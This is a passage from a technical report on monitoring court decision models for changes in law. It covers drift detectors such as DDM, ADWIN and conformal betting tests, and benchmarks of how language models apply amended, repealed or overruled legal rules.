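After the alarm, a new tree replaced the old one and predicted less accurately. The Estus decision had refined the idea of good faith without reversing it, so the discarded earlier cases were still useful. Even when an alarm correctly detects a change in the law, the obvious response of starting over without the old cases can make the model less accurate.

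The system detected Congress's 1984 amendment to Chapter 13 only under some settings, possibly because the amendment did not change the words "good faith." It added a separate requirement that debtors commit their disposable income to the plan if a creditor objects, which may have changed the good-faith rulings only indirectly. The small number of cases must also have made detection harder. Courts decided between five and six of these cases a year, so 12 cases span about two years.

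With this method, a lawyer can see which questions in the tree have changed and compare them with a recent judgment. A neural network has no such list of questions. Most later alarms use only whether the model's answer matched the ruling, so they work with any model but show less about what changed.

### Monitoring the error rate with DDM

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) is one of the best-known alarms of this kind. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It assumes that the model answers each case before it receives the correct answer. In a court, the correct answer would be a human ruling made independently of the model.

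1. After i rulings, calculate the model's error rate so far, pᵢ, and its standard error:

sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

2. Record the values of p and s at the point where their sum has been lowest. Call them p_min and s_min.
3. Issue a warning if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min.
4. Signal drift if pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min.
5. After a drift signal, train a new model on the cases since the warning. If the error rate falls back after a warning without reaching the drift level, treat the warning as a false alarm.

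Suppose a model gets 52 of its first 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 5.2 percent. The standard error is 0.702 percentage points, so DDM will signal drift when the running error rate plus its standard error (p + s) reaches 5.20 + 3 × 0.702 = 7.31 percent. A change in law then raises the error rate to 8.4 percent, as in the earlier example of a reversal on one issue.

DDM does not signal at once, because p is an average over all the cases and the first 1,000 hold it down. If errors arrive at exactly the expected rate, then after m more rulings

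p = (52 + 0.084m) / (1,000 + m)

The warning comes after 306 more rulings and the alarm after 922, when the error rate p is 6.74 percent and its standard deviation s is 0.57 percentage points, for a sum of 7.31 percent. Chance could easily move the alarm by several hundred cases in either direction.

The next table gives the number of rulings DDM needs on the expected path in this situation and three others.

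| What the court monitors | Error rate before | Error rate after | Rulings until warning | Rulings until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, after 1,000 stable rulings | 5.2% | 8.4% | 306 | 922 |
| All cases, after 10,000 stable rulings | 5.2% | 8.4% | 759 | 1,646 |
| All cases, after 1,000 stable rulings, every outcome reversed | 5.2% | 94.8% | 8 | 16 |
| The affected issue alone, after 40 stable rulings | 10% | 90% | 3 | 5 |

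A longer stable period makes DDM slower to detect a change, because more old cases dilute the new errors. This partly offsets the advantage of having more data. A court could restart the count each year, but its estimate of the normal error rate would then be less precise.

The most encouraging result is in the last row, where monitoring the affected issue separately detects the change after five cases on that issue. If the issue makes up 4 percent of the docket, that takes about 125 cases overall, compared with 922 when the court monitors only the total. The normal approximation is crude with only 40 past rulings, and a court with 50 separate monitors would get more false alarms than a court with one. But when staff have a specific reason to watch an issue, such as a new judgment, monitoring it separately detects a change much faster.

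These figures are counts of human rulings. If judges independently decide only one case in 20, and those cases are typical, the court handles about 18,400 cases before it has 922 rulings, which takes nearly two years at 10,000 cases a year. By then, the higher error rate has caused about 560 additional wrong results in cases that no judge reviewed.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM mostly on much larger changes. In six of their eight artificial datasets, the correct label of every example flips at the change. On one of these, a decision tree's final error rate was 49.0 percent without drift detection and 8.1 percent with it. But drift detection barely improved a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, on several datasets.

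They also tested DDM on electricity prices, a real dataset in which nobody knew when drift occurred. A decision tree trained on all the earlier data had an error rate of 18.7 percent on the last day. When DDM chose which data to keep, the rate was 10.4 percent, equal to the best result from any of the 134 training periods the researchers tried in hindsight. On census data from a single point in time, DDM never signalled drift. These results show that DDM can help a model recover from drift, but they are weak evidence of how quickly it would detect a moderate change in law.

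### What the error rate can miss

A changed rule does not always increase a model's errors. Hinder and colleagues argue that the connection between a model's error and a change in P(Y|X) is loose and depends heavily on the kind of model.

In the earlier example, the reversal raised the model's error rate on the issue from 10 to 90 percent. But if the model had only been guessing, its error rate would be 50 percent before and after, and an error-based alarm would not detect the reversal. A model that was usually wrong on the issue would appear to improve. Two changes can also cancel out in the overall error rate if errors rise on one issue and fall on another.

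*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) treats drift detection as one-sided because only a decline in performance calls for action. This makes sense for someone who just wants accurate predictions, but a court might also want to know about an unexplained improvement, since it could mean that judges have changed how they decide some cases.

The court should monitor the rulings themselves as well as the model's errors. If judges used to grant half the claims on an issue and now grant almost none, the change is obvious even if the model had been guessing.

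### Windows of adjustable length

DDM's average includes every case since it started, so old cases make it slower to detect a change. A simple alternative is to compare the latest 200 cases with the 200 before them, but someone has to choose the window length. A short window responds quickly to large changes but misses small ones, while a long window detects small changes but responds slowly.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposes ADWIN, an algorithm that adjusts the size of its window automatically. The window is a list of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. After each new result, ADWIN splits the list into an older and a newer part at different points and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, it signals a change, drops the oldest results and repeats the comparison. While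 nothing changes, the window keeps growing, which makes smaller differences detectable.

For n₀ older and n₁ newer results, one form of the threshold is

ε = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′)

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and σ² is the variance of the results in the window. The user chooses a tolerance for false alarms, δ, and the algorithm uses the stricter value δ′ = δ/n because it tests many possible splits of the n results. The threshold comes from a mathematical bound on how far averages can stray by chance, so Bifet and Gavaldà can give guarantees about false positives and false negatives.

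The guarantee makes ADWIN less sensitive to small changes. With δ set at 0.05 and 10,000 stable rulings behind it, ADWIN needs about 2,400 new rulings on the expected path to detect the same increase from 5.2 to 8.4 percent, compared with about 1,650 for DDM. After only 1,000 stable rulings, ADWIN would never signal on the expected path, because the older average is too uncertain for a 3.2-point difference to exceed the threshold.

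Any alarm has a version of this trade-off. According to *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025), a lower threshold detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms. In the DDM example, using two standard errors instead of three would shorten the wait from 922 rulings to 306. A court that only reviews some extra cases after an alarm can use a low threshold, while one that suspends the model needs a higher one.

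### Betting that the cases have changed

Conformal tests offer a stronger guarantee, which limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the standard tests in *WATCH* before extending them.

The first step is to score how strange each decided case is. A court could use one minus the probability the model assigned to the judge's ruling. If the model put the probability of a grant at 97 percent, a grant scores 0.03 and a denial scores 0.97. This score depends on the ruling as well as the facts, so it can change when the legal rule changes.

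The second step is to rank the new case's score among those of the earlier cases. If two of 99 earlier cases have higher scores, the new case's p-value is between 0.02 and 0.03, with a random number breaking ties. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The third step is to bet against that even spread. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by

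1 + ε(p − 0.5)

Setting ε to −1 is a bet on small p-values, which indicate strange cases. A p-value of 0.02 then multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the cases are exchangeable, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the game is fair and the bettor can't expect to grow rich. A result called Ville's inequality makes this precise:

P(wealth ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c

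A court that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks after every ruling for years. Twelve p-values of 0.02 in a row would trigger the alarm.

The guarantee makes alarms slower. Although the average multiplier is 1, repeated bets on ordinary cases usually lose money, because a few lucky sequences account for most of the average. With ε fixed at −1, only about 1 percent of the wealth would typically remain after 100 ordinary cases, and the bettor would have to win back the loss before an alarm could occur. Practical versions reduce these losses by spreading the wealth across several bets, including the option of not betting.

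*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports further difficulties from experiments with label shift. A standard conformal test could not detect a shift that was already present when monitoring began, because all the cases it compared came from the same new distribution. When the shift happened early in deployment, a large fraction of the tests still failed to detect it. A court should therefore compare new rulings with cases it knows were decided under the old law.

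Exchangeability also requires more than an unchanged rule. If a law firm files 50 similar claims in one week, the order of the cases carries information, and the test may correctly reject exchangeability even though the law is the same. Ville's inequality limits only the alarms caused by chance, so other changes in the docket can still trigger them.

### Concept shift and label shift

In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) divides the evidence from a conformal test into two parts. One part ranks each new case only among earlier cases with the same label. The other uses scores that depend only on the label, so it responds to changes in how common each label is. Each part has its own bets, and the product of the two wealths is a valid test of exchangeability.

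Vovk uses "concept shift" to mean a change in P(X|Y), the inputs typical of each label, which is different from concept drift as defined here. Vovk intends the term for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. If flu becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same, there is only label shift, whereas a new strain that causes different symptoms is concept shift.

In law, the facts come first and the ruling depends on them, so the two parts of the test have a different meaning. After the hurricane in the earlier example, roof claims make up more of both the granted and the denied claims, so P(X|Y) has changed and the test can report concept shift even though the rule is the same. A reversal on one issue also changes P(X|Y), because cases that used to be granted are now denied. A court could not tell from an alarm in this part of the test which of the two had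 happened.

Vovk's experiment used 9,298 images of handwritten digits. A general test for any violation of exchangeability multiplied its wealth by more than 10¹⁸. With the same underlying score, the concept-shift part reached about 10¹⁰ and the label-shift part exceeded the general test, so a change in how often each digit appeared could account for the violation. But a different score strengthened the evidence for concept shift and weakened the evidence for label shift. Because the relative sizes of the two parts depend on the score as well as the data, a court could not treat them as the proportions of two kinds of change.

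Vovk notes at the end of the paper that the same method works if another category with a limited number of values replaces the label. This suggests a version better suited to law, in which a court could group cases by legal issue and rank each ruling only among earlier rulings on that issue. An influx of roof claims would not cause an alarm by itself, but a sudden run of denials on an issue where judges used to grant claims would. Changes in the facts within an issue could still cause an alarm, so the categories would need to be fairly narrow.

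### Comparing the facts with and without the rulings

To identify the cause of an alarm, Prinster and colleagues' system, WATCH, runs two conformal tests, one on the inputs alone and one that also uses the labels. If the inputs change mildly, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, which prevents some unnecessary alarms. If only the test that uses labels raises an alarm, WATCH attributes it to a change in P(Y|X).

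The hypothetical example given for WATCH is a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. A somewhat younger group of patients need not trigger an alarm, but a much older group than any in the training data would, and so would a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children. Only the microbe causes concept drift, and WATCH can recognise it because the patients' ages have not changed. The same reasoning applies to a legal change that does not affect which cases are filed. If parties also change what they file, both tests may signal and the cause is harder to identify.

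Oda (2026) tries to measure the two kinds of change separately in *What Changed?* The method takes an older and a recent set of decided cases and trains two models to guess which set a case comes from. One model receives only the facts, and the other receives the facts and the ruling. If the facts alone reveal the period, P(X) has changed. If adding the ruling makes the guesses better, P(Y|X) has changed. In symbols, with Z for the period,

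I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

where I measures how much information one thing gives about another. The last term is zero if the rule is unchanged, however much the facts have changed.

This matches the legal question well. In the Florida example, you can't tell from a filing by a plaintiff who is mostly at fault whether the case came before or after the reform, but you usually can from the ruling. Oda's system also has a third output, "incomparable", for periods whose cases barely overlap. If every new case is unlike every old one, comparing them can't show whether the same facts would now get a different ruling.

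The method estimates these quantities with trained models, so a weak model may miss a real change. A new judge can also change the second term even if the law stays the same.

### Delay and false alarms in recent benchmarks

Oda compared this system with several others on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, with any change occurring at case 10,000. In one kind of stream a numerical threshold moved, in another a new logical rule replaced the old one, in a third only the inputs changed, and in a fourth nothing changed. Each kind had 10 runs.

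Cerqueira and colleagues introduced artificial changes into seven real datasets. Their label swap, described earlier, is the closest of these to a changed rule. They report an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if an alarm detects most changes and most of its signals are correct.

| Alarm | False-alarm rate (Oda) | Delay in cases when it detected a change (Oda) | Share of abrupt label changes detected (Cerqueira and colleagues) | F1 for abrupt label changes (Cerqueira and colleagues) |
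|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 56–5,320 | 47% | 0.16 |
| DDM | 65% | 21–660 | 21% | 0.09 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 90–690 | 7% | 0.09 |
| SEED | Not tested | Not tested | 58% | 0.37 |
| Oda's two-model system | 0% | 500–1,650 | Not tested | Not tested |

Page-Hinkley accumulates evidence that the error rate has risen above its average, and SEED compares parts of a window, somewhat like ADWIN. Oda's input-only detector missed every change in the rule, and the input-only detector in the other benchmark had an F1 score of 0.00, as expected from the earlier proof.

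The best of the 14 detectors that Cerqueira and colleagues tested had an F1 score of only 0.37, even though they had tuned each one on the other six datasets. One detector, GMA, found every label change, but only 5 to 8 percent of its alarms across the tests were correct. A court using it would have to investigate more than a dozen alarms for each real change.

ADWIN missed 60 percent of the changes when Oda moved a numerical threshold. This fits the calculation above, because moving a threshold changes the answer only for cases near it, so the error rate rises only slightly. Oda's own version of WATCH also missed 60 percent of these changes. When the whole logical rule changed, however, Oda's version of WATCH was much faster than the two-model system, needing only 34 to 51 cases.

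Oda's system had no false alarms or misses, but Oda designed both the system and the benchmark. With only 40 runs, the true false-alarm rate could also be as high as about 9 percent. Even so, the system's delay of 500 to 1,650 cases realistically indicates how many rulings a careful comparison might require.

Iovine and colleagues tested 10 detectors on 16 datasets with nine settings of the underlying model. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but it gave more false alarms than DDM and Page-Hinkley, which were slower. No detector was best on every measure, and gradual changes were generally harder to detect than abrupt ones, as Cerqueira and colleagues also found.

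Iovine and colleagues call DDM conservative, whereas Oda found false alarms in 80 percent of the runs where nothing changed. The two studies use different data and count false alarms differently, but the model DDM monitors probably matters too. In one of Iovine and colleagues' experiments, DDM averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms with one type of classifier and about 1,400 with another, on the same data.

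DDM's formula suggests one way this can happen. Suppose monitoring starts after 30 cases, a common starting point. A model with a true error rate of 5.2 percent has a 20 percent chance of making no mistakes in those cases, and a model with a 1 percent error rate has a 74 percent chance. If there are no mistakes, DDM records a minimum error rate of zero with a standard error of zero, and the next mistake sets off the alarm. An accurate model can therefore make a literal version of DDM less reliable, and a court should wait for many more cases before it sets the minimum.

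### How closely the benchmarks resemble a docket

Cerqueira and colleagues' datasets cover subjects such as road surfaces, electricity prices and gas sensors, and contain between 8,563 and 100,000 cases each. The researchers count a signal as correct if it comes within a set number of cases of an abrupt change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset. Even 500 cases is about nine times the length of Rissland and Friedman's entire series of bankruptcy cases. The benchmarks may be informative about a benefits agency with tens of thousands of claims a year, but they are not very informative about a specialised area of law in which judges decide a few cases a year.

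The changes are also larger than many legal changes. Relabeling a whole class is like requiring judges to deny every claim they would previously have granted. A typical amendment affects one issue, so its effect on the overall error rate is smaller and an alarm would take longer to detect it.

Drift is harder to detect in the benchmarks than in a court in one respect. Cerqueira and colleagues keep training the model on each new case, so it starts to learn the new rule, and its error rate may fall before an alarm has enough evidence. A court's fixed model would keep making the same mistakes, which is bad for litigants but gives the alarm a steadier signal.

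In that benchmark, each label arrives immediately after the prediction, whereas a court may wait months for a ruling. When Oda tested the effect of delay, the system detected a changed rule after 1,300 cases with immediate labels, 2,300 with labels 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 with labels 2,000 cases late. The delay didn't affect detection of changed inputs, which needs no labels. If judgments arrive a year after the filings, an alarm based on judgments will therefore be at least a year behind the filings, whatever algorithm the court uses. A later section discusses where a court can obtain earlier rulings.

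Cerqueira and colleagues also shuffle the cases to remove any drift already in the data. This gives them a known date of change but breaks up the clusters of related cases found on a real docket. DDM's standard error assumes that cases are independent, so it will be too small on a real docket.

In the earlier example, 100 rulings by five judges carried as much information as about 21 independent ones. The true standard error there is more than twice the one DDM would calculate, so a rise of three calculated standard errors is only about 1.4 true standard errors, which chance alone would often produce. A court could reduce the problem by counting each batch as one observation, but it would then have to wait longer for an alarm.

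## Language models given old, current and governing statute text

Every alarm in the previous section can be raised only after human rulings are available. A new statute is public on the day it takes effect, so a court could try to avoid this delay by giving its model the law along with the facts. The new statute is then a change in the input, which a detector can register. But the model must also be able to apply an unfamiliar provision. Large language models are the obvious candidates, and several research teams have tested how well they do this.

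### One case under two versions of a statute

*NitiBench+*, the benchmark of Thai legal questions mentioned earlier, began with an audit of 156,650 decisions from four Thai courts. The audit compared the text of each cited section on the decision date with its text on September 1, 2026. In 50.7 percent of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or disappeared. The figure was 67.1 percent for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the audit go back to 1935, and 23.3 percent for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016.

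The audit counts a decision if any cited section changed in any way, so half of the decisions would not necessarily come out differently today. To find out how much the changes matter, the team kept the facts and section numbers of a case fixed and varied only the text of the law.

The benchmark has 1,670 items, each with the facts of a real case, its date and one or more questions. In one setting, the model also receives the sections the court relied on, as they stood on the decision date. In the other, it receives the current text of the same sections. If the legislature has since repealed a section, the model receives no text for it in the second setting, so for repealed law the experiment measures the effect of missing text rather than misleading text.

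One item comes from a 2014 Supreme Court case about Thailand's Social Security Fund. An insured woman had died without a spouse, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed her old-age lump sum. Section 77 quater of the Social Security Act lists the relatives who can receive this money. The version in force, from 1999, did not include siblings, so the court rejected the claim. A 2015 amendment added siblings and grandparents, who now receive the money if no closer relative exists. A model given the 1999 text correctly answered that the sister could not claim, but when given the 2015 text it answered that she could.

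The second answer is a sensible reading of the 2015 text, and the only mistake was applying that text to a 2014 case.

Thirteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered every item three times in each setting. Three other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examiners' rubric, which combines the verdict with the quality of the reasoning.

| Law cited in the item | Items | Points lost with today's text | Verdicts matching the court's, text in force | Verdicts matching the court's, today's text |
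|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 487 | 0.01 | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 | 59.2% | 57.6% |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 | 58.4% | 53.9% |

The near-zero difference for unchanged law suggests that the other losses are real. But they are modest on a ten-point scale, and a court that uses a model to grant or deny claims would care most about the verdicts, which changed even less. The right text mainly improved the reasoning. Answers that reached the court's verdict scored an average of 0.29 points higher with the right text for amended law, and 0.95 points higher for repealed law.

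The effect on verdicts may be small partly because these models were weak. Even when given the right law, they disagreed with the court about four times in ten, and a model that often misapplies the right text has less accuracy to lose when given the wrong one. The results for individual models fit this explanation. Muse Glimmer 30B, the strongest of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while OpenThaiGPT 8B, one of the weakest, lost 0.09 and 0.48.

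Leading proprietary models apply Thai law much better. On a 500-item test set, 13 proprietary models that received the right sections matched the court's verdict in 72 to 92 percent of their answers. The team did not give these models today's text, so the effect of the wrong version on their accuracy is unknown. The effect could be larger, since the stronger open-weight models depended more on the text they received, or smaller, since the best models have already learned a lot of Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory alone, so it might detect that a section is newer than the case.

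### Changed rules and changed wording

Of the 759 amended items, 428 had an amendment that changed the rule relevant to the question, and 331 had one that changed only the wording. Giving models today's text lowered scores by 0.45 points on the items with a changed rule and had no effect on the others. The overall loss of 0.25 points is the average across both groups.

In one item, only the wording of the law changed. The Civil and Commercial Code used to divide marital property equally between "the man and the woman" on divorce, and now divides it equally between the spouses. Both versions give the same answer about the two plots of land in the item. In another item, a less noticeable edit to the Bankruptcy Act changed the rule. Section 116 used to protect people who had acquired rights in good faith from the effects of "the two preceding sections", but since 1999 it has referred only to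 section 115. It therefore no longer protects them from the effects of section 114, on which the court based its order.

A monitor that compares versions of a statute would have flagged all 759 items, although 44 percent involved only harmless rewording. That share might differ on an ordinary docket, because the team selected challenging cases that applied several provisions.

A court might hope to reduce these false alarms by ignoring small edits. *NitiBench+* measures the size of an edit by breaking each text into every sequence of three consecutive characters. If T(a) and T(b) are the sets of sequences in the old and new texts, the distance between the texts is

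d(a, b) = 1 − (number of sequences in both sets) / (number of sequences in either set)

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a distance of 1. Suppose a section contains 500 different sequences and the legislature inserts the word "not" into it. This removes about one sequence and adds about five, so the distance is d = 1 − 499/505, or roughly 0.01, even though the insertion could reverse every outcome under the section.

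The median distance in the benchmark was 0.34 for changed rules and 0.10 for changed wording. A threshold of 0.34 would therefore miss half of the rule changes, and lowering it to 0.10 would flag half of the harmless wording changes. Larger amendments tended to lower scores more, with a rank correlation of about 0.35. But even smaller edits lowered scores by 0.21 points on average when they changed the rule, so size is not a safe filter.

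Another option is to run the model on each case twice, once with each version of the statute, and send the case to a human if the answers differ. This check would ignore most rewording, but it would also miss any amendment that the model fails to apply. The studies described here did not test it as an alarm.

The experiment also shows a problem with the common practice of grading legal models by comparing the section numbers they cite with those the court cited. In the social security case, an answer based on either version would cite section 77 quater, so the wrong answer would get full marks for its citation. The same team examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that none graded models on the version of the law, though nine recorded it.

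The benchmark's numerical evidence on this point is weaker than it first appears. On items with a changed rule, today's text lowered the citation score by 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1 and the examiners' score by 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 10, so each fell by 4 to 5 percent of its range. The citation score therefore registered some of the damage, perhaps because models cited fewer of the right sections when the text no longer fitted the case. It still cannot detect a correct section number attached to the wrong text.

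### Invented amendments

A model may already have seen a real amendment during training, which makes it hard to tell whether its answer comes from the supplied text or from memory. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by writing their own revisions to statutes. They divided each article into parts, such as whom it applies to, the conduct it covers, the state of mind it requires and the sentence it imposes. They then defined 31 types of revision, including widening an article's scope, removing a condition and changing the length of the offender's sentence.

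No court has decided cases under an invented law, so researchers have no rulings to compare with the model's answers. Han and colleagues instead used metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's answers before and after a revision have the right logical relationship. Suppose an article punishes theft from homes and shops, and a revision removes homes. The model's prediction should then change for a theft from a home and stay the same for a theft from a shop.

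The five models in the study were reliable when the prediction should stay the same but struggled when it should change. The first result is not very reassuring, since a model that ignored the statute would also pass those tests. Language models adapted better only when the revision concerned sentencing. All the models did worse when a revision was implicit in the new wording than when it was explicit, and Han and colleagues suspect that the models were matching keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a Taiwanese benchmark, describes the failures as a return to outdated legal concepts from the training data.

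Newer models may follow revised text more closely. The models in the Thai experiment did use the text they received, since swapping the versions made their results worse. But a court has no reason to assume that its own model will follow a particular amendment. Before the model decides real cases under the new law, a lawyer could test it on a few invented cases whose outcome the amendment should change and a few whose outcome should stay the same.

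Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, use both kinds of test, but they vary the facts and presentation of a case, not the law in force. One of their measures gives credit for any change in the answer when a change is due. A court should also check that the new answer is correct, since a model could switch from one wrong sentence to another.

### When models choose the version themselves

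In the studies described so far, the researchers chose the law for the model, but a system used by a court would often have to work out which version governs. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The Civil Code replaced earlier statutes, such as the Contract Law, in January 2021, but the old statutes still govern many disputes about earlier events. A court in 2023 might have to apply the old law to a guarantee given in 2016. Half of the judgments applied the old statutes and half applied the Code.

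Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received samples of these cases, with the facts and the plaintiff's claims but not the court's reasoning. They had to name the applicable provisions and versions. The score is

provisions with the correct version / all provisions chosen by the court or the model

Suppose the court relied on two articles of the old Contract Law. A model that named one correctly, replaced the other with its Civil Code counterpart and added an irrelevant third article would score 1/3.

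Every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of the errors came from citing the Code where an earlier statute governed. The old-law and new-law cases have different facts, so this comparison is less controlled than the Thai one. But if the old-law cases were simply harder, one would expect more irrelevant citations and less consistent citing of the Code.

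Ignorance of the law does not explain the errors well. Models identified a provision's statute correctly in 88 to 100 percent of questions and correctly answered more than 80 percent of abstract questions about which version applies. They improved when the prompt reminded them to consider the timing of events and whether the new law was retroactive, although the reminder gave no rule for choosing. On old-law cases, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at its high reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from below 0.15 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from about 0.02 to about 0.11. This comparison used only old-law cases, so the reminder might also have made models choose the old law too often when the Code governed.

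*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), an Indian study, tested three chatbots on 60 contract cases. Ten were about specific performance and a 2018 amendment to the law on it. Specific performance is a court order that makes someone carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Indian judges used to have discretion over whether to grant it, but the amendment made it the normal remedy, with exceptions. On those ten cases, ChatGPT was right 70 percent of the time, Perplexity 60 percent and Meta AI 50 percent. On 20 cases about the formation of contracts, accuracy ranged from 80 to 100 percent.

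John and colleagues hypothesize that the large number of judgments from before 2018 outweighs the amendment in the models' training data, but they could not inspect that data. Perplexity searches the web before it answers and still got four of the ten cases wrong, which suggests that access to current sources was not enough.

Ten cases are too few to measure the size of the effect or to rank the chatbots. For ChatGPT's seven correct answers out of ten, an exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent. The ten cases may also have been harder for unrelated reasons. The prompt required a definite verdict even though the law is unsettled on whether the amendment applies to contracts made before 2018. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024.

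The chatbots' ratings of their own confidence, from 1 to 10, were a poor guide to their mistakes. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 19 of the 60 cases, Perplexity in nine and ChatGPT in four. A court that sent only low-confidence cases to a human would have missed all of these errors.

The Chinese and Indian results may be compatible if models tend to apply whichever version of the law is more common in their training data. Chinese legal writing since 2021 has focused on the Code, whereas Indian judges wrote about discretionary relief for decades before the amendment. The invented revisions in LawShift are not in the training data, so models would apply the original law there too. None of these studies measured the training data. If this explanation is right, a model would tend to apply the old law to new cases just after an amendment, but years later a newer model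 would tend to apply the new law to old cases that are still pending.

### Retrieving the version in force

In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to name the version of a Chinese statute in force on a given date, and the best score was 60.6 percent. When they named a version and asked only whether it was in force on that date, the best score was 92.9 percent. Some errors on the first task may be formatting errors, because GPT-5.4 often named the statute but left out the version tag. A court does not need to rely on a model's memory for such questions, because it could answer them without machine learning from an official database that lists each version's start and end dates.

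Retrieval systems search a collection of documents and add the most relevant ones to the model's input. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) presents one for French tax law, which changes almost every year. The standard corporate tax rate was 33⅓ percent in 2018, 31 percent in 2019 and 25 percent from 2022. Consecutive versions of an article may differ by only one number, so a search based on similarity of meaning can barely distinguish them. The system therefore first finds the five articles most relevant to the question, then uses stored dates to select the version of each that was in force at the date in the question.

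Across 11 models and 209 questions, the average accuracy was 3.0 percent from memory, 2.7 percent with the current text and 98.3 percent with the dated versions. We can infer little about ordinary legal questions from the two low figures, because Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that no model had answered correctly from memory in earlier trials, and the current text lacks the answer to all but one of them. The 98.3 percent is more informative because it shows that models can read the right figure from the right version almost every time.

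Retrieval was much less successful in the Thai experiment, where models searched for the law themselves. Searching the text in force instead of today's text recovered 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law, less than models gained when given the right sections directly. The searches found the court's sections 48 percent of the time with the historical collection and 40 percent with the current one. Retrieval probably worked better in the French experiment because 84 percent of its questions include the article number. The relevant provision usually isn't clear from the facts of a dispute, so a court's system would face a task closer to the Thai one.

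The French questions also state the relevant date, and the Thai system automatically filtered its search by the date of the decision. The decision date is often the wrong one. In the earlier Florida example, where the collision happened before the reform and the suit was filed after it, a search for the law in force on the day of judgment would return the right fault rule but the wrong time limit. The system therefore needs a separate date for each provision. As Huang and colleagues point out, filtering by date cannot solve this problem because someone must first decide which event counts.

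Legal judgment is harder than arithmetic for the models. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode on correctly calculated the number of days between two events 98 percent of the time, but correctly determined whether a fixed legal deadline had extinguished someone's right only 69 percent of the time.

Small failure rates at each stage add up. Suppose the invented court gives its model access to the law after the reversal on issue F. The system finds the right provision in 90 percent of F cases, selects the right version in 90 percent of those, and applies it correctly in 90 percent of what remains. It then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of F cases. If each failure produces a wrong result, about 108 of the 400 F cases would still go wrong each year, compared with 360 without the new law. The court would still need human rulings to find the remaining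 errors.

### Precedents that leave the statute unchanged

Always finding the version of the statute in force would not have revealed the change *Alice* made, because the decision left the statute's text unchanged. To detect such a change, a system must recognise how each new court decision affects earlier law.

Early tests of whether language models can recognize overruled precedent were simple. *LegalBench* (2023) tests whether a model can tell if a short passage overrules an earlier decision, and *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tests whether it can give the year in which a Supreme Court decision was overturned. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) set a more realistic task in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* They gave five models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier decisions and asked them to identify those decisions. The dataset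 has 236 pairs of cases, and the median opinion is about 17,600 words long.

Gemini 2.5 Pro listed all the overruled decisions in 73 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 71 percent, while the other three models did much worse. Some answers were incomplete. *Payne v. Tennessee*, for example, overruled two precedents, but one answer listed only one of them. A court's system using that answer would continue to treat the other as good law. Other answers listed a decision that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule, or one that did not appear in it at all.

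When the question named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 was right 75 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42 percent. Gemini answered "unknown" to 131 of the 236 questions, whereas GPT-5 did so for three but wrongly answered "false" to 55. For a court, "unknown" is safer than a wrong answer because it can prompt a human to review the case.

Both models scored 100 percent when Zhang and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether the earlier case had overruled the later one. The answer is always "false", so this question tests only whether a model knows that a court cannot overrule a future decision. The study also cannot measure how often models wrongly report that a precedent was overruled, because the correct answer to the original question is always "true". Such errors would matter in real cases, where most citations do not overrule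 the cited case.

GPT-5 named the overruled decisions in 82 percent of pairs from 1954 onward but only 35 percent of those before 1882. The modern figure is more relevant because the early group has only 17 pairs and a court would mainly need to process new judgments. All five models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. But the tests do not measure whether a model can work out how overruling a precedent changes the outcome of a particular case, which is harder than naming the overruled precedent.

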